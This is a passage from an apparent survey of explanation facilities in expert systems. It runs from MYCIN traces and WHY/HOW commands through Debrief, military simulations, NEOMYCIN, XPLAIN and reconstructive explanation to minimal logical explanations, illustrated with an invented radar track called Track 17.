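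"Why not civil?" is harder to answer. The engine never tried to determine whether Track 17 was civil, so the tree has no entry for Rule 4. A specialist modelled on MYCIN's would report that the aid had no reason to find out, as in the blood count example. That answer is faithful but of little use to an operator worried that the track might be an airliner. The answer would improve if the designers stored "suspect" and "civil" as two values of one property, as MYCIN stores the possible identities of an organism. The engine would then also try Rule 4 to find the property's value, and the tree would record that the rule failed. How designers store facts can therefore determine how well the aid answers "why not" questions, even when the choice has no effect on the recommendation.

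The answer could still mislead. If the engine stops checking a rule at the first condition that fails, the entry for Rule 4 will list only the missing civil code. The operator might infer that a civil code would be enough to classify the track as civil, but Rule 4 would still fail because the track is also off the air routes.

Gadbois (1988) wrote a real program for a similar task. A knowledgeable user defines the elements that make up a threatening event, and the program compares them with incoming track data and explains its conclusion in text. The user can change the definitions while the program is running, so if they object to an element of the explanation, they can revise the definition behind it.

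### What forward chaining changes

WHY depends on a goal, and a forward-running engine has none. It applies Rule 2 to Track 17 because the heading and range are already among its facts, and no other reason is available at that moment. HOW still works, since every conclusion comes from a rule and the facts that matched it. After the run, the facility can also trace the range forward, through Rule 2 to "closing" and through Rule 3 to the warning, which gives the operator much the same information as WHY would have.

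A forward record also includes firings (applications of a rule) that did not contribute to the result. Suppose the designers add a fifth rule that labels any track above 300 knots as fast. It would fire for Track 17, and a plain list of firings would show it beside the rules that led to the warning. The operator could easily mistake speed for a reason for the warning. To prevent this, the facility has to start from the warning, work back through the rules that supplied its conditions, and leave out the rest.

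Dobbs and Saunders (1990), in *Explanation Generation in Expert Systems*, describe a facility for a shell (a kit for building expert systems) that could run in either direction. They followed a design method that came from Randall Davis of the MYCIN team:

1. Choose the basic event to record.
2. Keep a record of these events.
3. Find a framework that makes sense of the record.
4. Write a program that explains it to the user.

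Davis used the tree of goals as the framework for his explanations because MYCIN reasoned backward from its goals. Dobbs and Saunders also recorded rule firings in order, but they needed a different framework because their shell kept its facts in slots attached to objects. A request for the value of an empty slot triggered the rules attached to that slot. To explain why a rule had fired, the facility needed information about how the shell had been trying to fill the slot.

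The facility can also explain why the system would ever need a fact, as well as why it needs the fact now. Fennel and Johannes take up this distinction, which Wick and Slagle had drawn, in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*. The facility can answer the general question from the rules alone, without a goal or a run. For example, it can answer that the aid uses range to decide whether a track is closing. MYCIN's specialists could answer such questions by listing every rule that used the fact.

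### ROSIE and the origin of rules and data

ROSIE was a programming language that RAND, an American research institute, developed for building expert systems. *Design of A Rule-Oriented System for Implementing Expertise* (Waterman, Anderson and colleagues, 1979) sets out an early design in which rules took effect when matching data appeared, which is called forward chaining. *An explanation facility for the ROSIE knowledge engineering language* (Florman, Kipps and colleagues, 1986) describes RAND's explanation facility for ROSIE. According to this paper, such facilities typically show the user why and how the system reached a conclusion, why it requested particular information, how rules and data got into the knowledge base, what a rule or set of rules is for, and why its use is justified.

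A record of how rules and data got into the system could help operators find an error that an ordinary trace conceals, such as the failure of the ship's own receiver. If the record shows that the receiver is the only source of "no transponder reply", and when it last picked up a reply from any aircraft, the operator can check whether it is working. A receiver that has picked up nothing for an hour near a busy air route has probably failed.

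Fennel and Johannes recommend that designers store each rule's originator, the date of its last update and the cases or tests it was derived from. If Rule 1 was last updated before the authorities closed the air routes, an operator who saw the date would have reason to question the rule, but could not learn from the date what its originator had assumed about the routes.

### Length, programming detail and control clauses

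A complete record can be longer than anyone wants to read. When a physician asked how MYCIN had used an organism's need for oxygen, the answer listed 17 rules by number: three that had used the fact, five that had failed because of it, and nine that would have used it but had failed for other reasons. MYCIN's designers kept such answers short by printing the full rule only on request, which helps a user who knows which rule to request. *Explanation Mechanisms for Knowledge-Based Models in the RAND Strategy Assessment System* (Davis, 1988), a user's manual for a large set of decision models, warns that the limiting factor is often the user's intuition about where to look. It adds that success depends on understanding the models from the top down, so the explanations work best for people who already know a good deal about the system.

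Traces also expose details that only a programmer would understand. MYCIN listed the possible identities of one organism as *E. coli* (.74), *Bacteroides* (.7) and six others with lower numbers. These eight certainty factors add up to 2.51, so they cannot be the probabilities of competing identities, although a physician might well read them that way. The HOW command could show which rules had produced the .74 but could not explain what the number meant.

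Some conditions are in a rule only to control when the engine uses it. Rule 184 provides weak evidence (.1) for *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Three of its conditions require the organism to be Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative. The fourth, that "the category of the organism is not known", describes the program's information rather than the organism, and appears to limit the rule to cases that lack better evidence. However, the English version lists this condition first, where it looks like evidence for *Pseudomonas*.

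Fennel and Johannes call such conditions screening clauses and advise designers to document the reason for each one. Printing these clauses makes an explanation confusing, but leaving them out would hide something that affected the result. Much of Clancey's critique of MYCIN also concerned design decisions hidden inside rules.

### Debrief: finding out which facts mattered

Researchers who built simulated soldiers and pilots for the armed forces encountered these faults on a larger scale. A simulated pilot acts inside the simulation and gives no advice for anyone to accept or reject, so it is not a decision aid, but trainees and instructors still need to know why it acted as it did. Johnson (1994), in *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves*, argued that explanations made from rule firings or paraphrased rules tend to fail because they contain too much about the program and too little about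 its subject matter.

The Debrief system explains the behaviour of TacAir-Soar, a rule-based program that flies a simulated fighter. One run involves more than 6,000 rule firings, which would take 100 minutes to read at one second each. Debrief records the simulated pilot's steps that the designers have marked as worth explaining, instead of the rule firings. With each step, it also records any changes in the pilot's picture of the situation since the last recorded step. A typical run produces several hundred records.

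After the mission, the user reads a summary and selects a statement to question, such as "I started using my weapons". Debrief then works as follows:

1. It reconstructs the situation in which the pilot made the decision.
2. It runs the pilot's decision-making program on that situation, disconnected from the simulator, to check that it makes the same decision again.
3. It removes one feature of the situation and runs the program again. If the decision changes, the feature mattered.
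4. It repeats this for the other features, and examines the parts of any complex feature that mattered.

Seven such variations were enough for the weapons decision. Debrief used two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to identify its relevant properties, which included its hostile identity, the pilot's choice of an interception path, and permission to fire under the rules of engagement. Debrief also found that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have flown toward the other aircraft and closed the distance. When the user asked how the rules of engagement had been met, Debrief answered that the aircraft was known to be hostile, that the fighter had identified it electronically, and that a radar surveillance aircraft had confirmed this.

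With Track 17, the same method would remove the five facts one at a time. The recommendation would disappear if any one of the missing transponder reply, the position, the heading or the range were removed, but it would stay if the speed were removed. The operator would see the four facts the recommendation depends on, without rule numbers or screening clauses.

Removing one fact at a time can miss facts that matter when two reasons are each sufficient for the same conclusion. Suppose another rule makes a track suspect if it took off from a hostile airfield, and Track 17 did. Removing only the missing transponder reply or only the airfield would leave the recommendation unchanged, because the other fact would still make the track suspect. Both facts would therefore appear irrelevant under this test, while a forward trace would show both rules. Formal methods of contrastive explanation can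 deal with this by considering combinations of facts.

Johnson also reports that Debrief may miss a reason that consists in the absence of something. Programmers can avoid this by storing an explicit value such as "unknown". Rule 1 depends on such a reason, and Debrief's method would work on it only because the aid stores "no transponder reply" as a fact. The reconstruction in the first step can also be inexact, because Debrief saves the situation after the pilot program has selected its next step, and that step may already have changed something. Debrief then looks for a state between two recorded ones in which the program would make the same decision.

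Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried Debrief while it was under development. Johnson writes that the trials confirmed that explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's performance and building confidence in it. He does not report how many pilots took part, how he measured their confidence, or how they compared with pilots who saw no explanations. He does report that the pilots kept wanting to question statements within the explanations, so he added a type of question about the simulated pilot's beliefs. They wanted to understand the simulated pilot's thinking and were little bothered by the stilted English.

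### Full Spectrum Command: a log and five questions

Full Spectrum Command was a US Army computer game for training captains. The player commanded a light infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers in an urban operation and gave each platoon a task, which the software divided into smaller tasks, down to the movements of individual soldiers. For example, it divided "clear building" into "secure building perimeter" and "assault building". Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) were concerned in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* that players who could not follow this process might blame the software for failures that their own orders had caused.

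The game keeps a log with five types of record: shots, new units, changes to units, new tasks and changes to tasks. A mission lasts 30 minutes to two hours and produces thousands or tens of thousands of records. The player and an instructor then go over what happened and why in an after-action review. A set of rules searches the log for nine kinds of important event, such as a platoon's first contact with the enemy, and marks them on a timeline. The player can replay the mission, click on a friendly soldier, and choose from five questions about that soldier's platoon: what its mission is, what the status of the mission is, how the platoon is organised, how many soldiers it has, and how much ammunition is left. Templates turn the relevant records into sentences, much as they did in MYCIN.

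All five answers describe a state without giving a reason. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledge that the facility cannot explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before the assault, because the software stores the order of the steps but not the tactical reasons for it. MYCIN's WHY command could at least show which goal a question served.

Early versions also answered questions about squads and four-soldier fire teams. The designers removed this feature, partly to keep the captain's attention on the platoons and partly because the answers showed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. That may have been sensible in a game meant to teach doctrine, but it also hid from the player evidence of a software fault, which a faithful explanation should expose and which would have helped someone checking the software.

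The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Sixty percent of the soldiers felt it had high training value, and 18 percent felt it had little or none. The results do not cover the explanations, so they do not show whether the explanations contributed to these ratings.

### OneSAF: reasons missing from the log

Researchers at the University of Southern California, where van Lent worked, later built an explanation system that they could connect to different simulators, including OneSAF, a military tactical simulation. *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, by Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues, lists three kinds of information the system needs: a definition of everything a simulated soldier can do, the starting scenario, and regular samples of the changing state of the simulated world. A user selects a soldier and a moment in the exercise, then chooses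 from a menu of questions about the soldier's health, weapons, location, task, unit, rules of engagement or target.

Core and colleagues also wanted such a system for checking the simulation. If a fault makes a simulated rifleman fire without consulting his rules of engagement, an observer may have to watch many runs before he takes a shot the rules forbid and reveals the fault. By questioning him about a single shot, a user could find out whether he had consulted the rules.

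OneSAF's logs did not show which group task was under way, so the researchers noted the start and end of each mission phase by hand and combined these times with the original plan. The system could then answer "What is your unit's current task?" with the planned task. Gomboc and colleagues point out that this answer is wrong when events depart from the plan, as when a unit has to withdraw.

An explanation that follows the log too closely could also mislead users. In one sample from Full Spectrum Command, the software created a task and updated it four times within two-thousandths of a second. The updates only filled in the task's definition, but a literal account would make it seem that the soldier kept changing his mind.

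The most serious gap was that the system could not give the reasons for actions. Before a OneSAF fire team enters a room, one soldier throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The software stored this as a fixed step in a procedure and did not record its purpose, so the system could not answer "Why did you throw a grenade into the room?" Gomboc and colleagues note the "total absence of why-style questions" among those it could answer. The researchers knew that people asked such questions. Van Lent, Core and colleagues, in *Explaining Intelligent Behavior in Military Simulations for Analysis and Tutoring*, mention a master list of more than a hundred types of question, which they drew from recordings of after-action reviews, discussions with experts and work with RAND.

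Core and colleagues found rules easier to explain than fixed procedures, but explaining them still required human help. A rule for firing a weapon may require that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the way, and that the rule has not already been applied. The last condition is internal bookkeeping, but nothing in the form of the rule distinguishes it from the others. Core and colleagues suggest that someone mark the real preconditions and effects beside each rule, where programmers who later change the rule are more likely to notice them.

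The researchers also connected the system to a simulation in which an Army captain tries to persuade a doctor to move his clinic. The system could answer some "why" questions about the simulation. For example, it explained that the negotiation had failed because the doctor no longer trusted the captain. To make such answers possible, the researchers had linked the rules about trust to English paraphrases. In 2006, they had not yet tested how well the explanations worked, but planned to do so with the Army Research Institute.

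## Explanations that give the reasons behind the rules

Clancey (1983) described the same gap in MYCIN in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, more than twenty years before the OneSAF case in which nobody had recorded why a soldier threw a grenade. Clancey was building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, and had expected to rely heavily on MYCIN's explanation facility, but it was of little use to students. The rules left out the medical reasons behind them, and the diagnostic strategy was only implicit in the order of their clauses.

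### What MYCIN's rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens a child's teeth. A trace can print the rule but not this reason. The reason is the same for every child, so MYCIN could prescribe correctly without it.

A physician who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If an infection might kill a child, it may be worth using a drug that stains the teeth. MYCIN could not explain this trade-off to its users.

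The reasons behind rules are hard to supply. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. It is also unclear where an explanation should stop, because each cause can be explained by a more detailed one, down to the chemistry of bone. He thought an explanation satisfies people once it reaches a pattern they already know, such as avoiding drugs that do visible harm. But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited this explanation, though Clancey still thought it was a useful memory aid.

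The missing strategy is less obvious. Rule 535 has five conditions: the patient has meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. If all five hold, there is weak evidence for two kinds of bacteria. The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checks them in order, so it establishes meningitis before considering the type, and this rule never leads it to ask whether a child is an alcoholic. Only the last condition is evidence for the bacteria. A trace prints all five the same way, and MYCIN cannot explain why it checked one before another.

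The order of the rules themselves has no medical meaning. MYCIN tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, which is the order in which people entered them. If a student asked why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, "Rule 535 comes before Rule 543" would be a faithful answer, but it would teach the student no medicine.

Clancey asked whether MYCIN should reason through the causes instead, and concluded that this would often fail because physicians can't usually observe how a bacterium entered the body and tend to infer it from the diagnosis. He wrote a separate program that related each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection. For Rule 535, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs, and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. MYCIN had done none of this reasoning. A justification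 therefore has to be true and support the rule but, unlike a trace, doesn't have to match the steps the program took.

### NEOMYCIN: strategy in rules of its own

MYCIN already had some meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. For pelvic abscesses, one meta-rule favoured trying rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention another group of bacteria. Printing this meta-rule would not reveal the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first.

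Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program that states such principles in general terms. Its meta-rules mention no diseases. The medical facts are stored separately, with labels that let the meta-rules find them. One meta-rule is to pursue any unusual causes of the current hypothesis. If that hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program proceeds as follows:

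1. It looks up the organisms labelled as unusual causes of bacterial meningitis, which include Gram-negative rods and *Listeria*.
2. It adds them to its list of hypotheses and takes them up in turn.
3. For Gram-negative rods, it finds that a low white blood cell count would be relevant.
4. Before asking about the count, it asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences, because it puts general questions before specific ones.

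The program can then cite the meta-rule it is following. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983) give an example in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*. The program asks whether a patient, Mary, has been in hospital recently. If the physician types WHY, it answers that it is looking generally into her medical history because it has not yet asked some general questions that could help with the diagnosis. MYCIN would have answered the same WHY by printing a rule about a disease.

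Hasling and colleagues distinguish concrete from abstract explanations of strategy. A concrete explanation is that the program is asking about Mary's medications to find out whether she takes penicillin. An abstract one adds that the program asks a general question before a specific one when it can. A student can apply the abstract version to the next patient, which explains why the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Institute funded the work through their training research programmes.

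Clancey reports that separating strategy from medicine took many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out what the clauses in MYCIN's rules were for. The meta-rules also have unstated reasons. For example, asking general questions first makes sense if the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. Clancey (1993) points out in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that a program with those conditions written in would need more facts, including whether the physician is in a hurry today, and might no longer apply the principle in cases where it would help.

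### XPLAIN and Explainable Expert Systems: keeping the derivation

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, observed that the programmer knows the reasons for each step but the finished program can run without them, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what baking powder does. His test case was a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. In 1979, he had medical students and fellows run it and ask questions aloud. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. The program could not answer, so Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make the heart more sensitive to the drug.

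Swartout's solution, XPLAIN, was a program that writes the advisory program and keeps a record of how it did so. It works from two bodies of knowledge. The domain model holds facts about causes, such as that low potassium in the blood can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The domain principles hold general methods. The principle for anticipating a drug's toxicity has three parts:

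- **Goal:** anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- **Rationale:** some finding in the patient causes a dangerous change that too much of the drug also causes.
- **Method:** if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, maintain it.

XPLAIN searches the domain model for everything that fits the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, because each can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can too much digitalis. XPLAIN therefore writes one step to check potassium and another to check calcium. It then breaks each step into smaller ones until it reaches built-in operations, and stores the whole tree of goals.

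When the finished advisor asks for the potassium level and the physician types "why?", the answer comes from that tree. Its first sentence gives the goal above the question, to anticipate digitalis toxicity. The next two come from the rationale, with the matching facts filled in: low potassium and digitalis both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over its rhythm, and this may cause fibrillation. The last sentence, that the program reduces the dose if potassium is low, comes from the method. The principles also mark bookkeeping steps so that the facility can leave them out for physicians. The old advisor printed such steps in full, including one that added a thyroid condition to its list of reasons for reducing the dose.

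This kind of justification has a claim to faithfulness that Clancey's added explanations lack, because it comes from the same knowledge as the advisor's code. But if the domain model contains a false cause, XPLAIN will write a bad step and give a fluent but false justification for it. A physician can at least see the false claim and dispute it, whereas a trace would not show it.

The Explainable Expert Systems (EES) framework extended this approach. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded it under its Strategic Computing Initiative, as Swartout, Paris and Moore (1991) report in *Explanations in knowledge systems*. Its main prototype recommended improvements to computer programs. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) lists other systems built with EES, which diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks and helped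 physicians prescribe for patients in cardiac intensive care. Much of the knowledge about how to explain carried over from one subject to the next.

The knowledge about each subject does not carry over, and someone has to supply it in a more abstract form than working rules require. Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues (1998), in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*, observe that developers were slow to adopt frameworks such as EES. They suggest that developers found the extra work burdensome because it didn't seem to help the system's main function of reasoning. This counts against the idea that a lack of good explanations holds systems back, since developers who had a method for producing better ones mostly kept building without it.

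### Track 17 explained in three ways

Suppose an operator asks why the aid recommends a radio warning to Track 17, the invented aircraft. The three answers below are all correct, but each depends on different knowledge.

| Kind of explanation | Answer | What someone must have encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The track is suspect because it sends no transponder reply and is outside every civil air route. It is closing because it is heading toward the ship at 30 nautical miles. Rule 3 recommends a warning for a suspect track that is closing. | The rules, a record of the run, and templates for turning both into English |
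| Strategic | The aid settled identity first, because a track known to be civil needs no warning at any range. It then checked the approach. | A separate rule to settle identity before movement, the reason for that rule, and labels marking "suspect" as a matter of identity and "closing" as a matter of movement |
| Justification | Airliners normally reply and keep to the routes, so this track is unlikely to be one. A warning now gives its crew about five minutes to answer or turn away. | Facts about airliners, the purpose of a warning, and the calculation of time from range and speed |

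Rule 3 contains the strategy only in the order of its conditions, "suspect and closing". If the designers reversed the conditions, the aid would make the same recommendation but ask for the heading and range first. As with MYCIN's rules, an operator reading Rule 3 could not tell whether its author chose the order for a reason.

The justification exposes a weakness in Rule 2, which uses a threshold of 40 nautical miles regardless of speed. An aircraft at 350 knots takes nearly seven minutes to cover that distance, but one at 600 knots takes four. The trace prints only "range under 40 nautical miles", but an operator who also knows that the warning is meant to give the crew time can see that it should come at a longer range for a faster aircraft.

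A justification helps more when it is carefully written. If it states that airliners keep to the routes while the routes are open and the weather is clear, it will alert the operator to the possibility that an airliner has been diverted. Without that condition, it gives the operator a plausible reason for a wrong conclusion. An XPLAIN-style system could derive Rule 1 from the fact about airliners and a general principle that a missing sign counts against an identity. Correcting the fact and rerunning the derivation would then update both the rule and its justification.

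By 1993, Clancey no longer regarded a justification as objective proof that a rule is correct, since people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule as circumstances change. He preferred to call it a design rationale, a record of what went wrong when the previous version was used and how the new version addresses it. For Rule 1, the rationale might be that an earlier version treated every silent aircraft as suspect and produced too many warnings to light aircraft on civil routes. An operator could learn from this what problem the rule was meant to solve, and so where it might not apply.

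### Reconstructive explanation and the test of faithfulness

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, moved explanation further from the trace. They argued that explanation facilities mostly served the engineers who maintained a system, because these facilities listed the system's detailed steps. An effective explanation for an end-user often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information that supports the result. They therefore treated explanation as a problem in its own right, to be solved by a separate process with its own knowledge of the subject. In Barzilay and colleagues' summary of this approach, the original system runs unchanged, and the explainer then builds a chain of causes from the input data to the system's conclusion.

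Human experts do something similar. A physician who recognises a disease at a glance may still explain the diagnosis to a student by working through the causes, and the student learns more from that than from hearing that the case looked familiar. But a chain of reasoning that leads to the right conclusion may not be the one the decision aid followed.

For Track 17, a reconstructive explainer using knowledge of air attack might report that the aircraft was silent, fast and heading for the ship. All three statements are true, and an officer might find them persuasive, but no rule uses speed. Debrief's method of changing one fact at a time would reveal that speed was a false reason.

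A reconstruction is most dangerous when the aid is wrong. Suppose a programmer types 400 instead of 40 in Rule 2, and the aid recommends a warning to a silent aircraft 300 nautical miles away. A trace would show the absurd limit, but a reconstruction could hide it by reporting only that the aircraft was silent, off the air routes and approaching, which all sound like sensible reasons. Southwick cautions that some explanations make users happy with a conclusion without giving them what they would need to refute it.

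Designs differ in how far the reconstruction departs from the aid's reasoning. Wick and Thompson still use the line of reasoning as one input. Kühn and Birk, in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describe a tool that does not rely on the trace at all. It reconstructs "possible lines of reasoning" that may justify the parts of a plan a user questions. Users should therefore read its explanations as arguments for the plan, which may differ from the reasoning that produced it.

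A reconstructed explanation can still be valuable. An officer deciding whether to send a warning needs to know whether there are good grounds for one and may not care which grounds the aid used, but an engineer or a board of inquiry looking for a fault does need to know. A reconstructive explainer can also serve as a check, because if it cannot find any path from the facts to the advice, something may be wrong with the rules. A designer who wants both benefits can show the reconstruction and the trace side by side, with labels. Moore and Paris take the stricter view that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if people are to trust it, and so must come from the same knowledge the system uses to solve problems.

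### Fitting the answer to the user

Early attempts to adapt explanations to users adjusted the amount of detail. Southwick describes one in TEIRESIAS, a program from the MYCIN project. It treated rules with high certainty factors as common knowledge and let users set a threshold for omitting them. This shortens the explanation, but a rule can be wrong even if its author was very confident in it.

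Later systems kept a user model, a record of what the user knows and wants. Darlington's (2008) review of explanation in healthcare systems describes OPADE, a European system for explaining drug prescriptions. OPADE distinguished the doctors and nurses who used it from the patients who received its reports. A user model that the program infers can cause confusion. Southwick notes that if the program changes its behaviour whenever it revises the model, people start choosing their responses to get the behaviour they want, and the model no longer describes them accurately.

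In EES, a planner composes each explanation from goals about what the user should know or do. The program-improvement prototype illustrates the process. Suppose it wants a programmer to replace one command of the language Lisp, SETQ, with another, SETF:

1. The planner starts from the goal that the user should make the replacement, and searches a library of strategies for achieving such goals.
2. It chooses a strategy by consulting the user model and a record of the conversation so far. Here it recommends the change and then motivates it by contrasting the two commands.
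3. Of the many differences between them, it selects the one that matters for the user's goal of making the program easier to maintain. SETQ assigns values only to simple variables, whereas SETF also works on "generalized variables".
4. The user model shows that this user has not met that term, so the planner adds a definition.
5. It stores the finished plan, including the purpose of each sentence and the strategies it could have used instead, and passes it on for conversion into English.

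The stored plan lets the facility answer follow-up questions. Moore and Paris report that people seeking advice often do not understand the first explanation and ask about it. MYCIN's WHY command could only move up to the next goal. In the method that Moore developed with Swartout, the facility checks what the explanation was meant to convey, identifies which part the question concerns, and can try a different strategy. It also avoids repeating what it has already told the user.

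An officer who is told that Track 17 is "unlikely to be an airliner" might ask "Why unlikely?", and then "What if its transponder is broken?" The facility can interpret the first question from its record of the conversation. To answer the second well, it needs facts about broken transponders, which may not have been encoded. Fluent answers might lead the officer to overestimate the aid's knowledge. One of the planner's goals is also to persuade the user to act, so it could select the most persuasive difference between two options and leave out one that counts against its advice.

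Some designers had the user go first. In a version of ONCOCIN, a cancer-treatment program descended from MYCIN, the physician entered a treatment plan and the program compared it with its own. According to Southwick, it then explained only the significant differences, starting with the most general.

### The Security Assistant

The Air Force Research Laboratory partly funded the explanation facility that Barzilay and colleagues built for the Security Assistant, which helps software engineers choose measures to protect a computer system. The assistant first asks what needs protecting and which kinds of damage matter. It then looks for defences that prevent each kind directly. If it finds no complete defence, it works out which attacks could cause the damage, what conditions would make those attacks possible, and how to prevent those conditions.

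In one example, the assistant recommends "nondiscretionary" security measures for a site called Ramstein, meaning access controls that individual users cannot relax. Its explanation is that the measures prevent illegal local logins, which could give an intruder illegal access. The intruder could then modify a data file called "ftdplan" and substitute false contents.

The explanation facility divides knowledge into three types, according to what it is for and who supplies it:

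- **Reasoning domain knowledge** is what the system needs to reach its conclusions. An expert in the subject supplies the rules.
- **Communication domain knowledge** is the same subject arranged as people talk about it, along with any facts needed only for explanation. A communication engineer, who specialises in presenting information, supplies it.
- **Domain communication knowledge** is knowledge of how to explain things in that field, such as what to mention first. The communication engineer supplies this too.

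The first two types differ more than one might expect. In the assistant's rules, "prevents" connects a defence, its location, the damage, the places where the defence works against that damage, and any other damage that would cancel the defence. In the model used for explanation, it connects only a defence and the damage it prevents.

To build the facility, experts write sample explanations, and the communication engineer identifies the concepts and relations in them. The developers then add rules that fill in this second model while the assistant reasons. The explainer therefore does no reasoning of its own about security. This differs from Wick and Thompson's approach and ties the explainer's account more closely to the assistant's conclusions. The connection depends on the added rules being right and on someone updating them when the original rules change.

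Simplification also has a drawback. If an explanation mentions only a defence and a kind of damage, an engineer cannot learn from it what could cancel the defence, although the assistant's rules take that into account. Barzilay and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to answer "Why are you asking?" with their method, because the second model does not follow the steps of the reasoning.

### The Strategy Development Assistant

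Military air planners break broad objectives into narrower ones until each is assigned to one aircraft on one mission. Russ and Valente's *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* describes the Strategy Development Assistant, a DARPA-funded aid for an early part of this work. Russ and Valente report that planners were wary of automating the whole process and felt they needed to understand the reasons for each step in detail. The assistant therefore proposes ways to divide an objective and leaves the choice to the planner.

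The screen shows each proposed sub-objective alongside the assumptions behind it. In one example, the assistant recommends defending friendly sea lanes because the enemy has the means to damage them. It does not recommend defending them against attack from the sea, because no enemy naval forces are in range. The assistant gets these facts from databases and infers whether each assumption holds.

A planner who disagrees with a recommendation can change an assumption behind it or override it. For example, a planner who has heard that enemy ships are on their way can mark naval forces as being in range, and the assistant updates its recommendation. To override a recommendation, the planner ticks or clears a box. The assistant's advice stays on the screen next to the planner's choice, so anyone can see where the two differ.

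Changing the assumption is more useful than an override alone, because it records the planner's reason as well as the decision. If later reports show that the ships have turned back, the assistant can then warn that an objective no longer makes sense. Russ and Valente still allowed overrides because they did not expect the assistant always to be right.

This design lets the planner do more with an explanation than accept or reject it. It suits many of the professionals Hoffman and colleagues interviewed, who liked to try a system on different cases. It also helps with bad data, which appears as fact in a trace. An operator who suspected that the ship's receiver had failed could mark Track 17's transponder reply as unknown, and the aid would no longer conclude that the track was suspect.

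How much of this is practical depends on the time available. Campaign planners may have hours to examine assumptions, while the operator watching Track 17 has about five minutes. Even planners may skip the explanations. Russ and Valente suggest that in an emergency a planner might wait to make changes until the assistant has divided objectives through several levels. The planner would then have far more assumptions to check and less time to do it. The paper reports no trial with planners, so it doesn't show how often they would inspect an assumption before accepting the plan built on it.

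## Logical methods for shorter and checkable explanations

A planner or operator who is short of time needs an explanation that contains everything the conclusion depends on and nothing else. Logicians define this exactly. A set of facts and rules entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever every member of the set is true. A minimal explanation is a set that entails the conclusion but no longer does if any one member is removed. A computer can check both conditions.

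### Minimal explanations of Track 17

The aid holds four rules and five facts about the invented aircraft Track 17. To find a minimal explanation of the radio warning, a program can remove these nine items one at a time and run the remaining rules on the remaining facts. If the warning still follows, the item stays out. Otherwise, the program puts it back before testing the next one.

The speed stays out and the other four facts go back, as they do with Debrief's method of removing one fact at a time. Rules 1, 2 and 3 also go back, and Rule 4 stays out.

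Seven items remain. No other minimal explanation exists, because the aid has only one rule for each of "suspect", "closing" and the warning.

Now suppose again that Track 17 took off from a hostile airfield, and that an extra rule makes any such track suspect. The warning then has two minimal explanations:

- the missing reply, position, heading and range, with Rules 1, 2 and 3;
- the airfield, heading and range, with the airfield rule and Rules 2 and 3.

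The order of removal determines which sufficient reason the program finds. If it removes the missing reply first, the airfield still makes the track suspect, so the reply stays out and the program ends with the airfield explanation. If it removes the airfield first, it ends with the missing reply. Debrief restored each fact before testing the next, but here removed items stay out, so one sufficient reason always remains.

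Finding one minimal explanation takes one run per item, or 11 runs in this case. Finding all of them can take far longer. If a conclusion needs ten conditions and the facts satisfy each in two independent ways, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal explanations, and with twenty conditions more than a million. Finding the shortest is easy if the conditions share no facts, since the program can pick the shorter way of meeting each. When they do share facts, a choice that shortens one part may lengthen another, and the program may have to compare many combinations. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026), a survey of explanation in one family of logic languages, identifies this computing time as an obstacle to using the methods on large problems.

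The shortest explanation is also not always the best to show. If intelligence officers withdrew the airfield report, an operator who had seen only the airfield explanation would think the warning was no longer justified, even though the other explanation still supported it. An aid that prints one explanation should therefore indicate whether others exist. Eiter and colleagues describe a tool, UCOREXPLAIN, that lets users rank rules by preference. An operator might prefer an explanation that relies on the ship's own sensors.

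The same search can find contradictions. If someone adds "do not warn Track 17" to the aid, the facts and rules can no longer all be true, and a minimal set of clashing items shows why. Eiter and colleagues note that programmers can recast most questions about such programs in this form. The approach has worked well for product configuration, where a clash between a customer's choices is easy to describe. They consider it unclear how, in general, to present a clashing set of rules to a non-expert.

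### Conclusions that rest on missing information

Many practical rules have exceptions. Suppose the designers revise Rule 1 so that a track is suspect if it sends no transponder reply, is outside every civil air route, and is not known to be on a diversion. The aid treats the last condition as met unless it can establish a diversion. If controllers later report one, the aid has to withdraw the conclusion "suspect". New facts can therefore cancel a conclusion, which was impossible under the original rules, so a complete explanation has to include which exceptions the aid could not establish.

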